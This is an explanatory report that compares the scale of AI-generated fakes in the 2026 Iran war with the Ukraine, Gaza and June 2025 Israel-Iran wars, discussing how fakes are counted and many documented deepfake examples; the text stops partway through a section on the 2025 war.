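# AI fakes in the 2026 Iran war: how their scale compares with earlier wars

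## What did researchers claim in March 2026, and how can the scale of fakes be measured?

The Iran war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel struck Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Israel, US bases and the Gulf states. False pictures of the fighting spread on social media from the first hours, as they do in most modern wars. This time, observers were struck by how many were made with generative AI, software that produces a realistic image, video or voice from a short written description.

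Two weeks into the war, the news agency AFP published the strongest version of this claim. *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown*, by Chopra, Dubey and Pestre, described an avalanche of AI-generated visuals "dwarfing anything seen in previous conflicts". Daily Sabah in Turkey ran the same text on 15 March as *AI fakes of Middle East war flood X feeds despite new policy* (2026). The article attributes the comparison only to "researchers say" and gives no count. It quotes two researchers by name, but neither compares this war with an earlier one. Joe Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that tracks disinformation, said that AI content about the war still flooded the feeds he monitors. Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech assessed a new rule on payments at X (formerly Twitter).

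Shayan Sardarizadeh, who debunks war footage for BBC Verify, had been more careful. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* reports that early on 4 March he said the war "might have already broken the record" for the number of AI-generated videos and images to go viral during a conflict. He gave no count either, but his claim is hedged, made under his own name, and limited to fakes that went viral. It was still quite bold, because he was comparing a war in its fifth day with wars that had lasted for years.

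Experts also told BBC Verify of an "unprecedented wave", in a report that the Ghanaian site MyJoyOnline reprinted. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), whose network of fact-checkers reports monthly counts, described an "unprecedented flood" of AI videos in *AI (and More) Shaping Gulf War Perceptions in Europe* (2026), dated 26 March. In a footnote, EDMO deferred the precise figures to mid-April, so it made the claim before the counting was done. The claim may still be right, because someone who looks at fakes every day for years will notice a large change before anybody has tabulated it. But impressions are much less reliable for telling a doubling from a sixfold rise, or a rise in AI fakes from a rise in fakes overall. Researchers in this field also use superlatives readily. EDMO's *The First AI War* had already given that title to the fighting of June 2025.

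The comparison covers three earlier wars. The Ukraine war here means the one that began with Russia's full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022. The Gaza war followed the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, and Israel and Iran fought the 12-day war from 13 to 24 June 2025. A total number of fakes for twelve days is hard to compare with a total for several years, so a fair comparison needs equal periods, such as the first two weeks of each war.

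### What counts as a fake

An *AI-generated fake* is an image, video or audio clip that someone makes entirely with a generative AI tool and passes off as real. One widely watched example from March 2026 shows Dubai's Burj Khalifa skyscraper in flames while a crowd runs towards it.

An *AI-altered image* is a real photograph or video that someone has changed or "enhanced" with AI, adding details that weren't in the original. AFP described a sharp, widely shared picture of a US pilot kneeling before a Kuwaiti local moments after parachuting from his jet (Al-Monitor, 2026). The pilot appears to have four fingers on each hand.

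*Recycled footage* is real but comes from another time or place. One viral clip that claimed to show the aftermath of a drone attack on the US embassy in Riyadh actually showed an earlier car accident in the city. *Game footage* comes from a video game, often the military simulator Arma 3. According to 404 Media (2026), people shared the same three Arma 3 clips at the outbreak of every new conflict for a decade, and the government of Pakistan once posted footage from the game. Neither kind needs AI, and both circulated from the start of the 2026 war. SpaceWar's *'Narrative war'* (2026), an AFP report of 4 March, lists recycled images and game footage alongside AI combat scenes.

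Some items fit more than one category, so anyone counting them has to decide where to put them. The Tehran Times, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, shared a satellite picture of heavy damage to the US naval base in Bahrain. BBC Verify matched it to a genuine satellite image from February 2025, with three vehicles parked in exactly the same spots. Google's detector also found SynthID, an invisible watermark in the output of the company's AI tools, which showed that someone had generated or edited the picture with one of them. The picture is therefore both an old image and an AI-altered one. A video on Benjamin Netanyahu's official account combines real footage with an AI voice to show the Israeli prime minister addressing Iranians in Farsi, a language he doesn't speak. EDMO uses one category for everything "created or manipulated using AI", so its AI figures merge AI-generated fakes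 with AI-altered images.

Some false claims dismiss genuine images as fake. After a deadly strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab, social media users wrongly accused news outlets of publishing a fake photograph of the destruction. Such accusations produce what researchers call the liar's dividend, the advantage people gain by dismissing genuine evidence as AI-made. They don't increase the number of AI fakes, but they can be included in the counts, as the discussion of user notes below shows.

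### Five measures

The easiest number to find is the count of *fact-checks*, published articles that test one claim, image or video. This count depends heavily on who does the checking. EDMO sends its member organisations a questionnaire every month and adds up the answers, so the total rises when more organisations reply, even if the number of fakes online stays the same. On average, 11 organisations replied in the summer of 2021 and 27 at the end of 2022, according to EDMO (2022). EDMO's *Israel-Iran War* (2025) draws on 31 for June 2025, and EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026) draws on 34 for March 2026.

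Staff time is the tighter limit on how many fact-checks are published. Dividing EDMO's totals by its respondents gives about 48 articles per organisation in June 2025 and about 50 in March 2026. That is roughly what one would expect if output depends on staff numbers and fact-checks about a war replace those on other subjects. Chopra and colleagues, writing from inside a newsroom, likewise say the fakes were growing faster than professional fact-checkers could debunk them. Once all fact-checkers are fully occupied, the number of fakes could double without increasing the number of articles.

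Fact-checkers also tend to choose claims that are spreading, that their own readers might see and that they have some hope of settling. The number of fact-checks can also differ from the number of fakes. If twenty outlets in twenty countries each debunk the burning Burj Khalifa, the count goes up by twenty for one fake. Conversely, Summers (2026), in *Old videos and AI fakes cloud Middle East conflict*, a fact-check for the Australian agency AAP, put several old and AI-made items under a single verdict.

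Fact-checks are still useful. In *AMMeBa*, Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024) had human raters sort the claims in more than 135,000 fact-checks, on all subjects, by type of manipulation. They found that AI-generated content was rare until the spring of 2023, and that real images with a false context were still the majority when the data ended that November. This is probably the best long baseline available, but it covers only English-language articles with a particular machine-readable tag, which 60% of fact-checkers in a 2023 survey used.

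The *share of fact-checks that involve AI* avoids some of these problems. If the network grows by a tenth, the numerator and denominator both grow, and the share stays the same. But the share still depends on what fact-checkers choose to check. A newsroom that finds AI fakes more newsworthy, or quicker to settle because a watermark detector gives the answer in seconds, will raise the share even if what circulates doesn't change. EDMO presents its figure as the share of *disinformation* made with AI, but it is a share of articles. The two are equal only if fact-checkers sample falsehoods evenly, and nobody thinks they do. The denominator of EDMO's monthly AI share also includes articles on vaccines, elections and immigration, so the share can change for reasons unrelated to a war.

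*The number of distinct fakes* is closer to what most people would understand by "how many". To measure it, someone has to collect the posts, group the copies and count each fake once. Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict* reports that the British charity Full Fact, which did a little of this, found at least 20 widely shared false or misleading images and videos, AI-made and otherwise, and warned that these were only a fraction of what was circulating. The count rises with the hours spent searching. There is also no agreed rule for deciding when two posts contain the same fake. A cropped copy with a new caption is presumably the same fake, but ten clips from ten runs of one prompt might count as ten fakes or one.

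A list of detected fakes also leaves out the ones that fooled everybody. Journalists at the Belgian broadcaster VRT could tell that a video of a rocket hitting the Burj Khalifa was fake partly because it came from an older AI model and the smoke looked cartoonish. As the tools improve, the share of fakes that go undetected probably grows. If so, any list understates the number of fakes in the later war relative to the earlier one.

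*Views* measure reach, which the other counts don't measure. BBC Verify put the views of AI-generated videos and fabricated satellite images about the war in the hundreds of millions. One AI video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv appeared in more than 300 posts, which users shared tens of thousands of times. That clip counts as one distinct fake but more than 300 posts. One person who scrolls past five copies adds five views and may believe none of them. A few popular fakes can also account for most of the views, in which case the total is a poor measure of how many fakes people made. Views can even double because a platform changes what it promotes, while the number of fakes stays the same.

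The last measure uses *notes written by users*. Volunteers on X can attach corrections to posts through Community Notes. Other volunteers rate each note, and it becomes visible only if raters with differing viewpoints find it helpful. X publishes all the notes, visible or not. For Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* (2026), Valerie Wirtschafter searched them for words connected with AI and found that such notes reached a record after the war began. A major advantage of this measure is that the same search works for any month, before or after a war starts.

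Wirtschafter warns that a note which mentions AI doesn't prove that anyone used AI, and that the data probably include the liar's dividend. Her search words include "bot", "bots" and "chatbot", which would match a note that accuses an account of being automated or one that corrects a chatbot's mistake about a genuine photograph. "Palm", once the name of a Google language model, could match a note about Dubai's Palm Jumeirah. A note that reads "this is not AI" also counts. Most notes never pass the test of agreement, and Chopra and colleagues cite a study by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas that put the unpublished share above 90%. The notes also cover only one platform, and their volume rises and falls with the number of volunteers who take part.

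In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, a study of the war in Sudan, Mohamed (2026) coded 106 of the most-liked comments under a post with an AI-generated recording of the army's commander. About 82% of the comments expressed distrust. AI made up only about a tenth of the themes in the distrustful comments, while distrust of the person who posted the recording made up 37%. People rejected the fake largely because they disliked its source. The sample is tiny, and commenters, unlike note-writers, aren't expected to give reasons. Still, the finding is a reason to treat user flags as a record of suspicion.

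### A sixfold rise with less falsehood

The measures can disagree completely, as an invented example shows. An earlier war produces 1,000 distinct fakes, 50 of them made or altered with AI. A later war produces 300 AI fakes, six times as many. The table gives two versions of the later war. In both, fact-checkers have time to write 200 articles, each about one fake picked at random.

| | Earlier war | Later war, AI replaces old footage | Later war, everything grows |
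|---|---|---|---|
| AI fakes | 50 | 300 | 300 |
| Recycled and game footage | 950 | 500 | 5,700 |
| All fakes | 1,000 | 800 | 6,000 |
| AI share | 5% | 37.5% | 5% |
| Expected AI articles among 200 fact-checks | 10 | 75 | 10 |

In the middle column, the total amount of falsehood falls by a fifth while AI fakes increase sixfold, because people who would once have reused an old clip from Syria now generate a fake with AI. The number of AI fact-checks rises seven and a half times, which overstates the growth in AI fakes, and the total number of fact-checks stays at 200, which doesn't show the decline in falsehood. In the right-hand column, AI fakes also increase sixfold, but the fact-checks don't change. When fact-checkers' capacity is fixed, the number of AI fact-checks measures AI's *share* of falsehood rather than the quantity of AI fakes.

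### Three readings of the claim

"Dwarfing anything seen in previous conflicts" could therefore mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The narrowest reading of the claim is that this war had more AI fakes than any earlier war. Sardarizadeh's remark fits this reading but covers only fakes that went viral. The right measure would be the number of distinct fakes found over equal periods with equal search effort, but hardly anyone has that data. The previous record was also low, because usable AI video is so recent.

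A second reading is that AI made up a larger share of the false material. Wirtschafter draws this contrast with the early days of the Gaza war, when AI content was a small fraction of the misleading claims in circulation. Shares of fact-checks and shares of notes can both be used to estimate this share, with the biases described above. The share can be larger even in a war with very little false material in total.

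The broadest reading is that there were more fakes of every kind, including recycled and video game footage. AFP's wording doesn't require this, but readers could easily take "avalanche" and "anything" that way. The headline of EDMO's March 2026 brief comes close to this reading, ranking disinformation about the war among the largest such phenomena ever detected in the EU. That ranking covers only what was detected, which depends on what 34 organisations had time to check. Testing this reading properly would require counting recycled footage as carefully as AI fakes, but researchers study old clips far less than new technology.

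## What did fakes look like in the Ukraine and Gaza wars?

Most of the early fakes in both wars were real pictures with false captions. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, nobody could generate a usable video from a written prompt. When the Gaza war began in October 2023, the popular AI tools mostly made still images. The war in Ukraine was still going on when cheap AI video arrived in 2025, so it allows a rough comparison of fakes before and after, with the same two armies and many of the same lies.

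### Ukraine in early 2022

False videos circulated on the day Russia invaded Ukraine. *Four years of war and disinformation in Ukraine* (2026), an overview by the Spanish fact-checkers Maldita.es, mentions footage of aircraft "over Ukraine" filmed in Russia two years earlier, and video game scenes presented as bombing. Poynter (2022) carried a fact-check of a 30-year-old photograph of a burning plane, supposedly a Russian warplane that Ukrainian forces had just shot down.

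Four days into the Ukraine war, Axios' *Ukraine misinformation spreads as users share videos out of context* (2022) reported that much of the misinformation began with everyday users, not with deepfakes or expert editing. Rachel Moran, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Axios that such posts often come from well-meaning people trying to make sense of events and feel less helpless. Euronews (2022) judged that the Russian and Ukrainian governments had also spread misinformation.

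The best count for this period comes from *Disinformation and war. Verification of false images about the Russian-Ukrainian conflict* (2023). García-Marín and Salvat-Martinrey coded all 326 false images and videos for January to April 2022 in #UkraineFacts, a database shared by more than 100 fact-checking organisations. They found that 63% used a picture in a false context and another 21% showed invented content. The invented content was not necessarily AI-made, since people can also invent pictures with an image editor, and generative AI was still rare in fact-checks on any subject until the spring of 2023. Of all the items, 49% favoured Russia and 45% favoured Ukraine.

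The same study provides a rough baseline for the start of a war. Fact-checkers logged 90 false visuals in the five days from 24 to 28 February, 51 in the first week of March and 34 in the second. Those 175 visuals, logged in under three weeks, made up more than half of the four-month total. The study counts each item once, however many countries it reached (about six on average), so its figures are closer to a count of distinct fakes than EDMO's article totals are.

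The count still includes only what fact-checkers found and submitted. Entries fell to 31 in May 2022 and to one in August, when people were surely still posting falsehoods about Ukraine. Press Gazette analysed a database of debunks during the first weeks and found that India had the most, with 211, ahead of Spain with 145. India is far from the fighting, but it has many fact-checkers.

Some of the cruellest falsehoods of 2022 didn't require a fake picture. After a Russian strike on a maternity hospital in Mariupol, Associated Press photographers photographed an injured pregnant woman, who later died. Russian officials called the agency's images falsified, and other people claimed that the woman was an actor. Montesse recounts for AFP, in *A year of disinformation around the war in Ukraine*, that Russian authorities also spread the idea that the massacre of civilians in Bucha, near Kyiv, was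 staged. In March 2022, EDMO's *5 disinformation narratives about the war in Ukraine* listed "the war is staged" first.

False claims that real photographs were staged are an older form of the liar's dividend, and they also increase the number of fact-checks without increasing the number of fakes. By 2026, people who wanted to dismiss a disturbing photograph could just call it AI, whereas in 2022 they had to claim that it showed actors wearing make-up.

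### The deepfake of Zelensky

A deepfake is a video or recording in which AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they never did. On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's invasion, a deepfake appeared of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender. To support it, hackers broke into the news channel Ukraine 24 and changed its on-air caption banner to announce the surrender, Fortune (2022) reported.

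The hacking succeeded, but the deepfake was unconvincing because the head matched the body badly. Fortune's explanation was that people who can break into a broadcaster's systems don't necessarily know how to forge a face. It guessed that only a few dozen people in the world could make a truly convincing deepfake.

Ukrainians had reasons to doubt the video besides its quality. Their government had already warned soldiers not to believe that the president would capitulate. Zelensky had also been posting videos daily, some filmed in the streets of Kyiv to disprove rumours that he had fled, so Ukrainians knew how he looked and sounded that month. He posted a denial the same day.

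Shane Huntley, who ran Google's team for tracking state-backed hackers, suggested the episode might show that people are "actually pretty aware of how easy it is to fake videos". His comment and Fortune's figure of a few dozen experts can both be right, because in 2022 it was easy to make a bad deepfake but very hard to make a good one.

A much better video would probably have failed too, because a president can deny a fake within hours, on every channel, to an audience waiting to hear from him. Later fakes about Ukraine mostly avoided targets who could respond this way.

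### From a general to unknown soldiers

The next well-known deepfake also impersonated a famous figure, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then commander-in-chief of Ukraine's armed forces. It circulated in Slovakia in November 2023 and had him calling Zelensky a "traitor" and urging Ukrainians to rise up against the president. EDMO's *In November, a clear attempt to drive a wedge* (2023) describes it as AI-generated audio with the general's voice. Unlike the surrender video, it built on real friction between the two men. EDMO considered it a worrying development, although AI played a part in only about 4% of its members' fact-checks that month.

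Two years later, the people shown in the fakes were mostly anonymous. Kohanets reports in *Deepfake Blitz* that on 5 November 2025 Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, warned of a wave of AI videos on TikTok that claimed to show a "mass surrender" near the besieged city of Pokrovsk. A post on X the same day said thousands of Ukrainian soldiers were surrendering there. In *Fact Check*, an article for the site Lead Stories, Malashenko (2025) found a generative AI tool's watermark on the clips.

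The most famous clip of the wave shows a young man in uniform crying in the back of a military vehicle. He says he is 23, is on his way to Chasiv Yar and doesn't want to die. DW's *Fact check* (2025) found it in hundreds of posts and a dozen languages, and the most popular copy, on a Hungarian X account, had at least 1.8 million views. Ukraine doesn't conscript men under 25, the helmet is wrong, and the face belongs to Vladimir Ivanov, a Russian who streams video games as Kussia88. Full Fact's *Fake video of Ukrainian soldier crying circulates online* adds that the camouflage pattern on his sleeve shifts as he raises his hands.

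DW traced the clip to a since-deleted TikTok account, @fantomoko, which had posted dozens of similar videos. Some carried the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, so Sora made at least some of them. It is less certain which tool made the clip with Ivanov's face.

The face of Aleksei Gubanov, a critic of Vladimir Putin who lives in New York, also kept appearing. He told DW that somebody had used his likeness without his consent. Ivanov, by contrast, supports the war, according to the Bulgarian fact-check *Това видео с украински войник, който плаче, е създадено с изкуствен интелект* (Станимирова, 2026). Whoever ran the account seems to have picked faces for convenience rather than for their politics.

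Most of the @fantomoko videos had only a few thousand views. Two passed 800,000, one passed 1.5 million and the most popular passed 2.1 million. Those four had at least 5.2 million views between them, and the dozens of others added very little. Someone who can generate a clip in minutes can get millions of views even if most of the clips fail.

Copies then spread far beyond the original account. Prothom Alo's *As Ukraine battles for key city, pro-Russian accounts wage AI war*, an AFP report, lists posts in Greek, Romanian, Bulgarian, Czech, Polish and French, along with a Russian weekly and a Serbian tabloid. TikTok told AFP it had deleted the accounts that appeared to be behind the videos, but by then one of them had several million views.

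Labels didn't do much to stop people from believing the fakes. *How Sora-Generated Videos Are Used to Discredit Ukrainian Soldiers*, by Georgia's Myth Detector, found Facebook users who thought the videos were real even though the Sora logo was visible. One uploader had even stated in the video's description that it was AI-made.

The fake video of a crying Ukrainian soldier kept circulating after fact-checkers debunked it. It reappeared on Facebook in September 2026, in a compilation that Full Fact's *Video compilation includes fake video of crying Ukrainian soldier* (2026) covered, and Станимирова was still debunking it in Bulgaria that November. After a year in circulation, an AI fake is much like any other old clip, which makes it hard to classify in a scheme that counts AI fakes and recycled footage separately.

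New versions kept coming. According to Maldita.es, the Ukrainian fact-checkers StopFake examined 14 TikTok posts in February 2026 in which fake soldiers argue with supposed politicians, and found that the posts had more than 3.7 million views in total. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2026) report in *Deepfakes of frontline Ukrainian soldiers aim to undermine morale* that the detection company Sensity found more than 1,000 similar videos across social media, and based its analysis on a core set of 60 that it had identified as AI-manipulated. The figure of 60 is safer, because "similar" is vague and a company that sells detection has some interest in the problem looking large.

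"The old fear was one fake video of a president," said Sensity's founder, Francesco Cavalli. Now, he said, there are thousands of videos for smaller audiences, and none has to go viral. The view counts above only partly support him, because a handful of videos drew most of the views in November 2025. But he is right that the target has changed from presidents to unknown conscripts, who can't hold a press conference to deny that they wept.

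### Fake flags

*Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (Bern, 2026), a September report for the Institute for the Study of War, found that Russian sources were increasingly relying on AI-generated and AI-altered videos to claim territory that Russia hadn't taken. By November 2026 the institute, an American think tank that maps the front line, had identified 35 such videos, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026). In one, a soldier far too large for the scene stands with a Russian flag outside a village in the Kharkiv region, then vanishes. A week after a military blogger published it, Russia's defence ministry announced that Russia had captured the village, but Ukraine's General Staff put Russian forces 10 kilometres away.

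Many of these are what this report calls AI-altered images, real views of a town with soldiers added. They also appear to be meant for an unusual audience, the units' own commanders. The institute's Daniel Mealie thinks individual units make them on their own initiative, and people familiar with the Kremlin described officers who invent conquests because their superiors demand results.

In early December the military analyst Rob Lee said the Russian command had removed a regiment commander, reportedly for presenting AI-manipulated videos as proof of advances. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026) relays the story, but the dismissal remains unconfirmed. If it happened, a few viewers up the chain of command mattered more than millions on TikTok, and view counts would not measure the videos' importance.

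The institute identified the 35 videos months after March 2026, so they don't help in judging what researchers said that month. They do show that Ukraine isn't simply an "earlier war", since it began before the 2026 Iran war and continued afterwards, with AI fakes still increasing. *Vermehrt KI-Slop zu Ukraine und Selenskyj*, published by the Austrian news agency APA in October 2026, reported a clear rise over the past year in AI "slop", low-quality AI content that people spread in bulk, and found that it was strikingly often about Ukraine.

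### Before and after cheap video

The Ukraine war is a good case for judging the effect of AI tools because the messages barely changed. Pablo Maristany de las Casas of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue told AFP that the weeping soldiers belong to a story told since the start of the invasion, in which Zelensky sends the young and the old to the front against their will. Ani Grigoryan, head of the fact-checking unit at the Armenian outlet CivilNet, likewise told Maldita.es that propagandists use AI to scale up and translate existing narratives, not to invent new ones.

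The form of the fakes changed a lot. Recycled footage can only show what somebody once filmed. There may be plenty of old clips of exhausted soldiers, but hardly any in which a man gives his age, names the town where he expects to die and begs the viewer for help. Anyone with a video generator can make that scene, then make it again with a different face. This suggests that AI fakes partly added to the older kinds and didn't simply replace them. Filipe Pardal of the Portuguese fact-checkers Polígrafo supports this view, saying that people still misuse old images of the war.

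Only a count of recycled footage about Ukraine in late 2025 would settle the matter, and there doesn't seem to be one. The total amount of false content about the war may well have fallen in some places. Fact-checkers in Japan and Turkey told Maldita.es that disinformation about Ukraine had decreased considerably there as the public lost interest.

As the tools changed between 2022 and 2025, platforms also changed what they promote and whom they pay. The war went from a sudden invasion, when people around the world were looking for footage, to a grinding fight over single towns. García-Marín and Salvat-Martinrey's figures show that fact-checks cluster sharply in the first weeks of a war, so one would expect far more fakes in February 2022 than in an ordinary month of the fourth year. The wave of AI fakes in November 2025 came without a new invasion to set it off, which makes it stronger evidence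 about the tools, though it includes only a few dozen well-documented videos.

### Gaza from October 2023

By the time the Gaza war began, anyone could produce a realistic picture with tools such as Midjourney or DALL-E. Many observers therefore expected AI to matter more in that war than it had in Ukraine.

EDMO's *Disinformation about Israel/Hamas conflict flooded the EU in October* (2023) found that the main technique early in the Gaza war was to share old images and videos with misleading captions. Fact-checkers sometimes found AI-generated images, but their volume was "not particularly relevant". The five false stories that EDMO found had circulated most widely in the EU that month included pictures of Syrian victims passed off as Palestinians and the "Pallywood" conspiracy theory, which holds that Palestinians hire actors to play the victims of Israeli violence. The only AI example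 in that list was a fake picture of a Palestinian flag at Atlético Madrid's stadium, one of several images that exaggerated support for the Palestinian side.

Other observers agreed. Tommaso Canetta of EDMO told DW's *Fact check* (2023) that there were some AI images but "not much" compared with the quantity of old pictures. Canetta also edited EDMO's monthly reports, so his comment doesn't independently confirm them. *Generative AI and Deepfakes in the Israel-Hamas Conflict* (2023), by the Singapore fact-checking group Black Dot Research, noted a relatively low proportion of deepfakes and sophisticated AI content. Poynter (2023) described AI's lack of influence on the information ecosystem at the time, and quoted the Oxford researcher Felix Simon on how often misinformation starts with prominent people, who can spread falsehoods to millions of followers without forged pictures.

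Jacob (2023), in *October Was Rife With Misinformation About The Israel-Gaza War*, counted 68 fact-checks about the war that the Indian site BOOM published that month. AI-generated, deepfake or video game content appeared in 13% of them, which works out to nine. Because this category includes video game footage, it is much broader than AI alone. BOOM also reports that it debunked at least seven clips from the video game Arma 3. If all seven are among the nine, no more than two fact-checks, or about 3%, dealt with AI.

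The 3% is only a rough indication, because it rests on two cases out of 68 from a single newsroom with its own audience. It does agree with what EDMO's members were seeing in Europe. BOOM's 13% covers a merged category, so comparing it with an AI share from 2026 would underestimate the growth by a factor of four.

AI may have remained marginal because the image generators of 2023 made only still images. Of all the false claims BOOM checked that October, on every subject, 81% spread as video. Anyone who wanted video of an air raid could take footage from Arma 3 or from Syria, which looked better than anything AI could then produce.

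### The AI images that did travel

Even a small number of fakes can reach a large audience. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told DW that two images that go "super viral" can reach hundreds of millions of people.

One of the best-known AI pictures from the war's first weeks shows a father leading five children away from rubble. Users on X and Instagram shared it many times, and it had hundreds of thousands of views. The father's right shoulder is too high, two of the boys' hands merge, and several feet have the wrong number of toes. Another AI picture, of a baby crying in the wreckage, went viral in the war's earliest days, according to WHYY's *Fake babies, real horror*.

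These AI images were fakes because people passed them off as photographs. But unlike the March 2026 fake of the Burj Khalifa on fire, they depicted something that was happening. Black Dot Research points out that many authentic pictures of injured children in Gaza were circulating at the same time.

A deepfake of the model Bella Hadid did contain a false claim of fact. Hadid, whose father is Palestinian, had called for a ceasefire. Somebody replaced her voice and changed her mouth movements in a video of a 2016 speech about her Lyme disease, so that she seemed to apologise for her past remarks and stand with Israel. Millions of people saw it, and pro-Israel accounts announced that she had changed her mind.

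Other AI images and videos became fakes only when people shared them without the original explanation. An Israeli user posted AI images of cheering crowds with flags and explained in Hebrew that they showed an imagined "victory picture" for the country, but others left the explanation out. A deepfake from February 2023, in which President Joe Biden announces a military draft, was recycled in a similar way. The original included a statement from its creator that it was AI-made. A version without that statement appeared on TikTok a week into the Gaza war and collected more than 200,000 likes, according to The Soufan Center's *IntelBrief* (2023).

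People used the most widely shared AI image of the Gaza war as a slogan, and it wasn't really a fake. In late May 2024, after an Israeli strike killed dozens of people in a camp for displaced Palestinians in Rafah, Instagram users shared the picture tens of millions of times within days. It shows endless rows of tents, some arranged to spell "All Eyes on Rafah". It looks nothing like Rafah, and hardly anyone can have taken it for a news photograph.

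The image doesn't count as an AI-generated fake here because people didn't pass it off as real. But a tally of AI images by views would put it far ahead of everything else from Gaza, and might make it look as if AI fakes began to dominate the war in 2024.

### What the two wars shared

Both wars began with many posts of old footage, video game clips and accusations that the victims were acting. Some falsehoods linked the two wars. In October 2023, for example, a forged BBC report claimed that Ukraine had supplied Hamas with weapons, and Russian-aligned networks amplified it. A few AI fakes became famous in the opening phases of both wars, but counts of fakes from those periods included almost none made with AI.

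In Ukraine, the best-documented AI fakes impersonated Ukrainian leaders and later ordinary soldiers, to make the country look ready to give up. In Gaza, private accounts that supported either side posted most of the AI pictures, and many of these were meant to evoke sympathy or pride more than to convince people that a particular event had happened. Gaza's early AI fakes were also nearly all still images, whereas the fakes of weeping Ukrainian soldiers were videos with speech.

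The March 2026 claim depends heavily on the baseline. Almost any amount of AI video would far exceed what appeared in the opening weeks of the Ukraine war, or the at most two AI cases among BOOM's 68. Ukraine in the winter of 2025–26 is a more demanding comparison, because people already had the new tools and were using them on a war in its fourth year.

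## What was new in the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran?

The 12-day war of June 2025 was probably the first in which AI fakes took up a large part of fact-checkers' work, and several observers said so almost at once. About a week into the war, BBC Verify's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation* quoted Emmanuelle Saliba of GetReal, a company that detects manipulated media, as saying this was the first time anyone had seen generative AI "used at scale during a conflict". EDMO then published *The First AI War*, by Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking group based in Canada. In *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World*, Alimardani and Gregory (2025) wrote that AI had taken disinformation "to an industrial level".

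None of them gave a count. They were comparing June 2025 with their memories of Ukraine, Gaza and unrest inside Iran. AI fakes had been so rare in those conflicts that a few dozen convincing ones would have seemed like a new kind of war. The clashes between India and Pakistan in May 2025 were an intermediate case. A deepfake of a Pakistani army spokesman admitting the loss of two jets reached Indian news outlets, but old clips and video game footage were still common.

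In 2026 the Reuters Institute wrote in *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* that the new Iran war "may be the first one" in which generative AI played a key role, although the June 2025 war had already been called the first AI war.

### Jets, ruins and a prison gate

BBC Verify found that the three most viewed fake videos had together drawn over 100 million views across several platforms. It didn't identify the three, which may not all have been AI-made. The highest counts it gives for single fakes are 27 million views for an AI image of dozens of missiles falling on Tel Aviv, and 21.1 million on TikTok for a flight simulator clip presented as an Israeli F-35 being shot down. The online verification group Geoconfirmed said that some recycled videos of Iran's October 2024 strikes on Israel had also passed 20 million views. So at the top end, AI fakes, game footage and old clips all drew similar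 numbers of views.

Downed F-35s were one of the most persistent subjects. If all the clips had been real, Iran would have destroyed 15% of Israel's F-35 fleet, according to Lisa Kaplan of the analysis company Alethea. She also said accounts her company had linked to Russian influence operations were driving some of the interest, since Russia gains if people doubt American weapons. Iranian state television showed an AI image of a wrecked F-35 with a misplaced Star of David and untouched grass around the crash site. In another image, the people around the jet were as big as the nearby vehicles. State television withdrew the claim on 10 July and blamed a "Zionist psychological operation".

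The Tehran Times posted a bird's-eye video of a flattened city with the caption "Doomsday in Tel Aviv". Factnameh traced it to an Arabic-language TikTok account that regularly makes AI scenes of imaginary destruction. The post stayed online even after it received a Community Note. Three other Iranian outlets published a compilation of almost entirely AI-made footage showing Tel Aviv "before and after" the war.

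Other AI videos showed Ben Gurion airport in ruins. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch* covers a clip of wrecked airliners at an Israeli airport. Fact-checkers at the German broadcaster BR24 noticed that the clip had passenger windows floating in mid-air where the fuselage had holes, and an ambulance that drove through the frame twice.

Some AI fakes came in matching pairs, such as a video of a crowd of Israelis chanting "Iran, we are sorry" and one of Iranians in Tehran chanting "we love Israel". The video of the Israelis had more than 4.9 million views, although it carried the watermark of Google's video generator Veo. GetReal linked other clips, of damaged Israeli aircraft and buildings, to the then-new Veo 3, according to The Star's *Tech-fueled misinformation distorts Iran-Israel fighting* (2025).

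The best-known pro-Israeli fake concerned a real attack, Israel's bombing on 23 June of Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many dissidents. Israel's foreign minister posted a clip in which a neat explosion blows the entrance gates apart. It was online within an hour of the strike, and Sky News and the BBC shared it. A panel of deepfake analysts run by WITNESS, the human rights organisation where Alimardani and Gregory work, concluded that the clip was probably AI-made. It contained still pictures of the gates from a 2021 article, so it may count as AI-altered rather than wholly AI-generated. The clip also misrepresented the attack, which killed local residents, commuters and prisoners.

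Experts sometimes disagreed about what was fake. On 15 June Iranian state media circulated a video of a bombed apartment building on Borhan Street in Tehran. Nobody disputes that Israel struck the street and killed civilians there. Some of the WITNESS panel's detection tools found signs of generative AI in the video, and its experts pointed to physical inconsistencies, but BBC Verify and Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, found no conclusive evidence of fakery.

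Old footage also spread widely. A viral TikTok video of "the largest attack on Israel in history" actually showed the American bombing of Baghdad in 2003, with the cries of shocked onlookers apparently added. Another TikTok user presented the same bombing as an attack on Iran. BOOM found that the news channel Zee News had shown a restaurant fire in Tajikistan as an Iranian strike on an Israeli ministry. Israel's army also posted old footage of missile barrages, and a Community Note was added to its post.

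### One fact-check in five

The best count for the 12-day war comes from a study that Yasur, Ram and Ring (2025) wrote for the Israel Internet Association, a non-profit, with the English title *Ballistic Fakes*. They searched Google's database of fact-checks for "Israel" or "Iran" in 17 languages, covering 13 to 24 June, and removed items that weren't about the war. If an article covered several fakes, they counted each separately. This gave 534 fact-checks from 47 organisations. They analysed another 58, from two Israeli groups, separately. An outside coder recorded the type of deception in each.

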